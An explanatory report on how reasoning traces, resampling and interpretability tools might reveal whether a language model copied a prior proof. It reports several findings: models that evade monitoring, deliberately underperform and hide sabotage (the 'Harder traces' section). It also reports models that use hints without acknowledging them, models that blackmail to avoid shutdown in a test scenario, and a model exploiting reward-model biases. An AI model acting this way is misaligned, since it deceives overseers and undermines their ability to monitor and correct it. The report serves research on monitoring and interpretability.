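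These results only partly help to identify copying. A model can probably recall, without writing anything, that colour swaps are used in map colouring, much as it can use a simple hint. Applying the swap to a difficult map takes many steps, which the model will probably have to write down. A trace should therefore show how the model used an idea more reliably than where the idea came from.

METR's detection task was also easier than investigating a disputed proof, because a model that gets its answer from a puzzle in an email writes things unrelated to the mathematics. But a model applying a lemma writes ordinary mathematics whether it remembered the lemma or came up with it independently.

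### Harder traces to read

Newer models' reasoning traces may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model's documentation, "a substantial decrease".

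OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide its reasoning. It found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text. Nobody is known to have told Astra to conceal its sources when it worked on mathematics, so the tests don't show that it concealed them. Still, given these findings, a source missing from an Astra trace is weaker evidence that the model didn't use that source than it would be for an older model.

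Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more computation without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. A model with opaque reasoning could search through many options and write down only the one it chose, which would look like recall.

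Outsiders often can't read the original trace. Redwood Research received only summaries of the traces from OpenAI's and Google's models and the newest Claude models. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the summaries may have left out some acknowledgements.

Redwood Research found that every Claude model it tested still followed some of the hints in the hint test, although the newer ones did so less often than the models in the 2025 study. Anthropic had written in recent safety documents that the test was no longer informative because its newer models hardly used the hints.

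### Removing a sentence and running the model again

Researchers can change a trace as well as read it, then see what the model does next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Anchors* to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer.

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Go back to just before the sentence, and have the model write a new sentence and continue, again 100 times.
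3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare how often each answer appears in the two sets of runs.

The comparison uses a standard measure of the difference between two distributions,

D = Σₐ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a with the original sentence and q(a) is the share without it. D is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

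In one example, the model had to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed toward 5 × 4 = 20. This familiar shortcut fails here because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, whose leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary, and its chance of a right answer rose sharply at that point. It didn't explain why 20 was wrong until sentence 66.

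Cutting the trace after sentence 13 and forcing an immediate answer wouldn't have shown that this sentence mattered, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. Across 20 traces, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The traces came from one model with 14 billion parameters working on ten problems, so other models may behave differently.

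An investigator can apply the same test to a suspected copy. In an invented example, a model trying to prove the four-colour theorem writes, "Kempe's proof deals with a country that has five neighbours." It then makes Kempe's mistake of assuming that two colour swaps can't interfere with each other. The investigator runs 100 continuations with that sentence and 100 without it. In 30 of the second set, the sentence the model writes in its place also mentions Kempe's proof, so the investigator discards them. The table shows the rest.

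| Runs | Number | Made Kempe's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Sentence replaced, but Kempe's proof came up later | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Sentence replaced, and Kempe's proof never came up | 30 | 6 (20%) |

The mistake appeared in 34 of the 70 runs with a replaced sentence, or 49%. By that count, the sentence looks only moderately important, with D = 0.10. If the investigator counts only the 30 runs in which Kempe's proof never came up, D rises to 0.53. That figure may be too high, because these 30 runs differ from the others in more than the missing sentence. A model that happens to find a different method has no reason to mention Kempe and little opportunity to make his mistake.

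Even a large effect would show only that bringing up Kempe's proof leads the model into his mistake. It wouldn't show which document the model learned the proof from. The six mistakes in the last row could be independent, or the model could have used the proof without naming it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that deleted ideas often come back. They counted how many times they had to replace a sentence before its content stayed out of the trace. They tested this on a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about planning were hard to remove and had a relatively large effect on the decision, while sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect, although they read like the model's motive. A stated reason for choosing or dropping a method may have just as little effect on that choice.

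The replacement sentence should also come from the model. Sentences the researchers wrote or took from another context usually had little effect, because the model ignored or soon overrode them. Suitable sentences sampled from the model at that point in the trace had much larger effects.

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that a model had used without mentioning. They took the reasoning trace the model wrote after seeing a hint, copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If a remembered proof affects reasoning in the same way, it could influence many small choices, and removing any single sentence would reveal little of that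 influence.

### Right answers after meaningless traces

The experiments so far are based on the assumption that the text of a trace is related to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. Their training examples included a log from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. The log listed every square that A* considered, including those that led nowhere.

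The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path and the search log from a different one. Models trained on these examples did about as well as those trained on the right logs, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The models trained on swapped logs wrote what looked like a detailed search, with options considered and abandoned, but it wasn't a search of the maze they were solving.

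*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2-sized models solving computer-generated school mathematics problems. Models trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds without ever writing a valid trace. Even when models were trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces with unnecessary steps also wrote unnecessary steps, so a detour in a trace can be a style learned from the training data.

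Larger, pretrained models can also learn from incorrect traces. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as thoughts, describes Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions. The models did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones, when the final answers were correct in both cases.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cautions that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning, and its experiments didn't measure faithfulness. Its models were also small and built for a single task, whereas METR studied large models on problems they couldn't solve without writing out their reasoning. Still, text that looks like search doesn't prove that a model searched, especially when the model was trained on examples of people or programs searching.

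A model can also reason correctly in its trace and then give a wrong answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models chains of logical operations, some with invented names such as "DREM", which is true when its two inputs match. On 450 chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors. In every one, it worked through all seven steps correctly, reached "True" and then answered "False". When the researchers showed it the same working in a new conversation, it read off the right result all 31 times.

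Rao and colleagues also checked whether the errors came from familiar operations. On chains of two DREM operations, all 14 of Claude's wrong answers matched what the ordinary "and" would give. They interpret this as the model substituting an operation it knew, which would be a misapplied strategy. But on these chains a wrong answer can match "and" only when the model answers "False" and the correct answer is "True", so a general tendency to answer "False", which appeared on the longer chains, would produce the same pattern.

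### Which records would help in a dispute

In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the trace of the successful run would be weak evidence by itself. Traces from every run, including failures, would show how the model usually approaches the problem. If the successful run never mentions the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but 60 of 100 failed runs cite them while building the same kind of layers, the model evidently links those papers to this construction. The traces would have to be complete, unlike the abridged one from the unit-distance proof.

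Timestamps can rule out some sources. Suppose an agent first proposes layers at 14:05. If it opened one of those papers at 14:02, the paper is a likely source. If it first opened the paper at 16:30, the idea can't have come from that page, though it could still have come from the training data. The log of retrieved pages should include search results, because an agent can pick up an idea from a summary without opening the page.

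Messages between agents matter too, because a method could appear complete in one agent's trace after another agent spent hours finding it. An investigator would have to follow the messages back to the first trace that contains the idea.

If the laboratory also saved that agent's full context and the exact model version, the investigator could run a removal test starting just before the idea first appeared.

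## What interpretability can show

Researchers can also run a removal test inside a model. They suppress an idea in the model's internal computation, rather than deleting a sentence from its reasoning trace, and check whether the model changes its method. This test is part of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its output. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can run it only on open models.

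### Activations, features and interventions

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's activations. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Researchers often find that a direction, or fixed pattern across the activations, corresponds to a concept such as Texas. They call this direction a feature, and it is active when the activations contain a good deal of that pattern.

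An active feature shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature and let the model continue. Ablation removes the feature's direction from the activations, and steering adds more of it. Suppose there were only two activations, (3, 4), and the feature's direction was (1, 0). Ablation would give (0, 4), and steering with a strength of 2 would give (5, 4). If ablating the Texas feature changes the model's answer, the answer depended on that feature.

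### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the features that led a model to one output token and how they influenced each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs that is made of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The substitute for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
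2. Run the prompt and record what the original model does. Add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output.
4. Connect the nodes. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight linking the two.
5. Delete the nodes and connections that matter least. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
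6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
7. Suppress or swap these groups in the original model, and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it contributes 1 to the Texas feature's input. The sum of all such contributions determines how active the Texas feature is.

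The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original.

### Four examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of Claude's computation, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore combined two remembered facts, not just recalled a finished sentence. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association contributed to the answer.

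Claude also mixed memory with calculation when doing arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. Claude had memorised the last-digit rule as an entry in an addition table, and the feature for that rule was also active when it predicted times in astronomical records and years in journal citations. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from training text, separately from how it adds.

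The third example shows planning. Claude had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. Claude ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". So Claude had considered more than one ending in advance and written towards one of them. The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

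In the fourth example, Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. Claude's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed it got this by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. This is good evidence of copying from the context, because the supposed calculation depended on the answer it was meant to produce.

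Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose these examples from the successes. The examples show that a language model can combine facts, plan a few words ahead and work backwards, but they don't show how often it does.

### Can researchers separate recall from reasoning?

Attribution graphs explain one answer at a time. Other researchers have looked for a difference between recall and reasoning that would apply to many answers.

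Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave four open models questions that call for reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that call for memory, such as the capital of the United States. They recorded the activations just before each answer and calculated the direction

r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on memory questions.

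Adding r to the activations generally improved reasoning, though by very different amounts. On the reasoning questions in one test, the score of Google's Gemma2-9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 20.8% to 21.7%. Subtracting r generally improved recall, and raised Gemma2-9B's score on the memory questions in the same test from 37.5% to 50.1%.

Hong and colleagues then subtracted r while models solved reasoning problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which changes details such as the numbers in some of those problems. Scores fell more on the changed problems than on the originals, and a very small subtraction slightly improved scores on the originals. The researchers suggest that the models had seen the originals in training and partly relied on memory to solve them.

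This method could help detect recall, but it can't identify a source. The direction separates kinds of question, and a model could recall Kempe's flawed proof and still need much reasoning to write it out. Hong and colleagues also define memorisation as doing worse on changed questions. They say it is unknown whether this involves the same mechanism as counterfactual memorisation, which is measured by comparing models trained with and without a document. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examines whether the direction moves during further training. Because it may, an investigator should recalculate it for each version of a model.

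Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, changed the weights instead of the activations. Loss curvature describes how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move away from their trained values. The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply in a few directions, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting the passage correctly. Each passage depends on different directions, so these look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on remain curved.

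The researchers divided each weight matrix into simple components and estimated the average curvature of each. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, they kept enough of the most curved components to make up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. After the edit, the model could recite 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. The table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on different tasks.

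| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may have suffered because the model had memorised sums, as Claude had memorised its addition table, or because arithmetic needs precise calculating mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which.

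An investigator could apply this edit to a model and see whether a suspected approach disappears, but the result would be hard to interpret. The edit damaged common facts much less than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. A famous failed proof might therefore survive the edit even if the model had memorised it. The edit might also remove an original argument because the argument needed arithmetic.

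### Do networks search internally?

Some of the best evidence of internal look-ahead comes from chess. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a neural network that suggests moves to a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, in positions with a single best line of play. When they altered the activations for one square at a time, the square where a later move in that line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also trained a simple program to read the best move two turns ahead from the activations, and it was right 92% of the time.

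Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

A network can also find the right move and then discard it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. Most of these moves began a line involving a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Its look-ahead still worked in these positions. When the researchers steered it away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

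This resembles the Einstellung effect in people. It also means that a familiar wrong answer doesn't prove the model never found an alternative, since a habit may have overridden one.

Leela's training encouraged look-ahead more directly than a language model's does. Its network learned to predict which moves a search program would examine most often, whereas much of the text that language models train on gives a result without the search that produced it.

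For language models, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* showed planning over a single line of verse. A study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for intermediate ideas that a model doesn't write down. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the layer's activations and h_final is those of the last layer. J describes how a small change in the middle of the model affects its final activations, for the current token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary that generally makes the model more likely to write that word at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

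Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither word appeared in the output, so the model had evidently calculated the answer internally in two steps.

Another experiment showed that these representations affect what the model says. Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split its internal representation of each item into a small part that the lens could read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

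None of these language-model experiments follows a model through a research-level problem. The poem experiment shows a model choosing between options, and the silent calculation experiment shows it taking successive steps, but neither shows it testing an approach, rejecting it and trying another. Any long search would also have to continue in the written trace.

### What would count as copying inside a model

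An investigator might be able to use these tools to test whether a model copied a particular prior attempt. They would need to find all of the following:

1. A representation of that attempt is active before the model chooses its method.
2. Suppressing the representation makes the method less common, and suppressing an unrelated one equally strongly does not.
3. The model can still solve other problems of the same kind while the representation is suppressed.

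Kempe's failed proof that four colours are enough for any map shows why the last condition matters. The standard proof for five colours uses the same colour swaps correctly. In a hypothetical example, an investigator suppresses different features in a model and asks it for both proofs 100 times.

| Feature suppressed | Runs with Kempe's mistake | Valid five-colour proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 |
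| An unrelated feature | 68 | 89 |
| Kempe's 1879 proof | 20 | 88 |
| Colour swaps in general | 3 | 10 |

The third row would be strong evidence that the model was copying Kempe. The last row wouldn't be, because a model that can't swap colours can't make his mistake, whether it would otherwise have copied the argument or found it independently.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments comes close to this test. Other researchers had trained a model on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, one bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for giving answers that fit some of the other biases, but never directly for writing such verses, though it often wrote them anyway. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features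 linked to the biases in the documents, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

The researchers knew which documents had introduced the idea, and suppressing its representation changed the behaviour. But a feature's activity alone is weak evidence of influence. The main feature was active in all 100 chat prompts the researchers tried, whatever the subject, so its activity before a poem didn't show that it influenced the poem. The further training also made the idea's influence easier to trace than that of a single paper among billions of documents.

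### Where the test could fail

If a model learned colour swaps from thousands of pages, an investigator has no single prior attempt to suppress, and the feature for swaps would be active whether the model was following habit or searching. The last-digit feature that Claude used to add 36 and 59 was also active in many unrelated texts. For a strategy this common, the investigator would have to test whether the model considered alternatives, which is harder than testing whether one representation mattered.

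The tools may also miss a representation that is there. The basic Jacobian lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a failed proof rarely has a one-token name. A model can also use information without putting it in a form the lens can read. In one experiment, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the tense directly. Anthropic reports that Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked the whole set of representations the lens can read. Claude might also recall a known method without anything appearing in the lens.

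Backup pathways can hide copying even when an investigator suppresses the right feature. The Dallas example had two routes to "Austin", and blocking one could leave the other working. A model might remember both Kempe's name and the wording of his argument, and use the wording if the name is suppressed. A later layer could also reconstruct the suppressed idea. When researchers developed the lens, they dealt with a similar problem by holding the relevant representations at their original values in every layer and at every token. An investigator could similarly hold the representation of a suspected idea at zero, but only along pathways already identified.

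The opposite error is also possible, because suppressing a minor influence can change the outcome. The model trained on the invented documents had also learned directly to recommend chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "chocolate", mostly because of general cooking features. But suppressing the features linked to the documents changed the answer to "vegetables". Similarly, if two methods are almost equally likely, a small influence from a prior attempt could decide between them, and an investigator might mistake that influence for the main source of the method.

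Attribution graphs also have gaps. They trace a substitute model, and without corrections, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them, and one could contain a memory of a failed proof. The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one token to another. In the cosine example, the graph showed how Claude used the suggested answer but not why it attended to it. If a prior attempt affected a model mainly by directing its attention, the graph could miss it.

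The main practical obstacle is the length of the runs. Each graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say that understanding one usually takes a trained person one or two hours when the method works. The runs on the FrontierMath problem that Naskręcki analysed used roughly 100,000 tokens each. Reading a graph for every token of one run would take 100,000 to 200,000 hours, or at least 50 years of full-time work.

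An investigator could use the resampling method from *Thought Anchors* to find the sentences that most affected the choice of approach, then build graphs only for those. But if there were three decisive tokens, and each graph had an independent one-in-four chance of explaining its token satisfactorily, the chance of explaining all three would be under 2%. There might also be no decisive sentence to examine if a remembered attempt influenced many small choices, as unmentioned hints seemed to do in *Thought Branches*.
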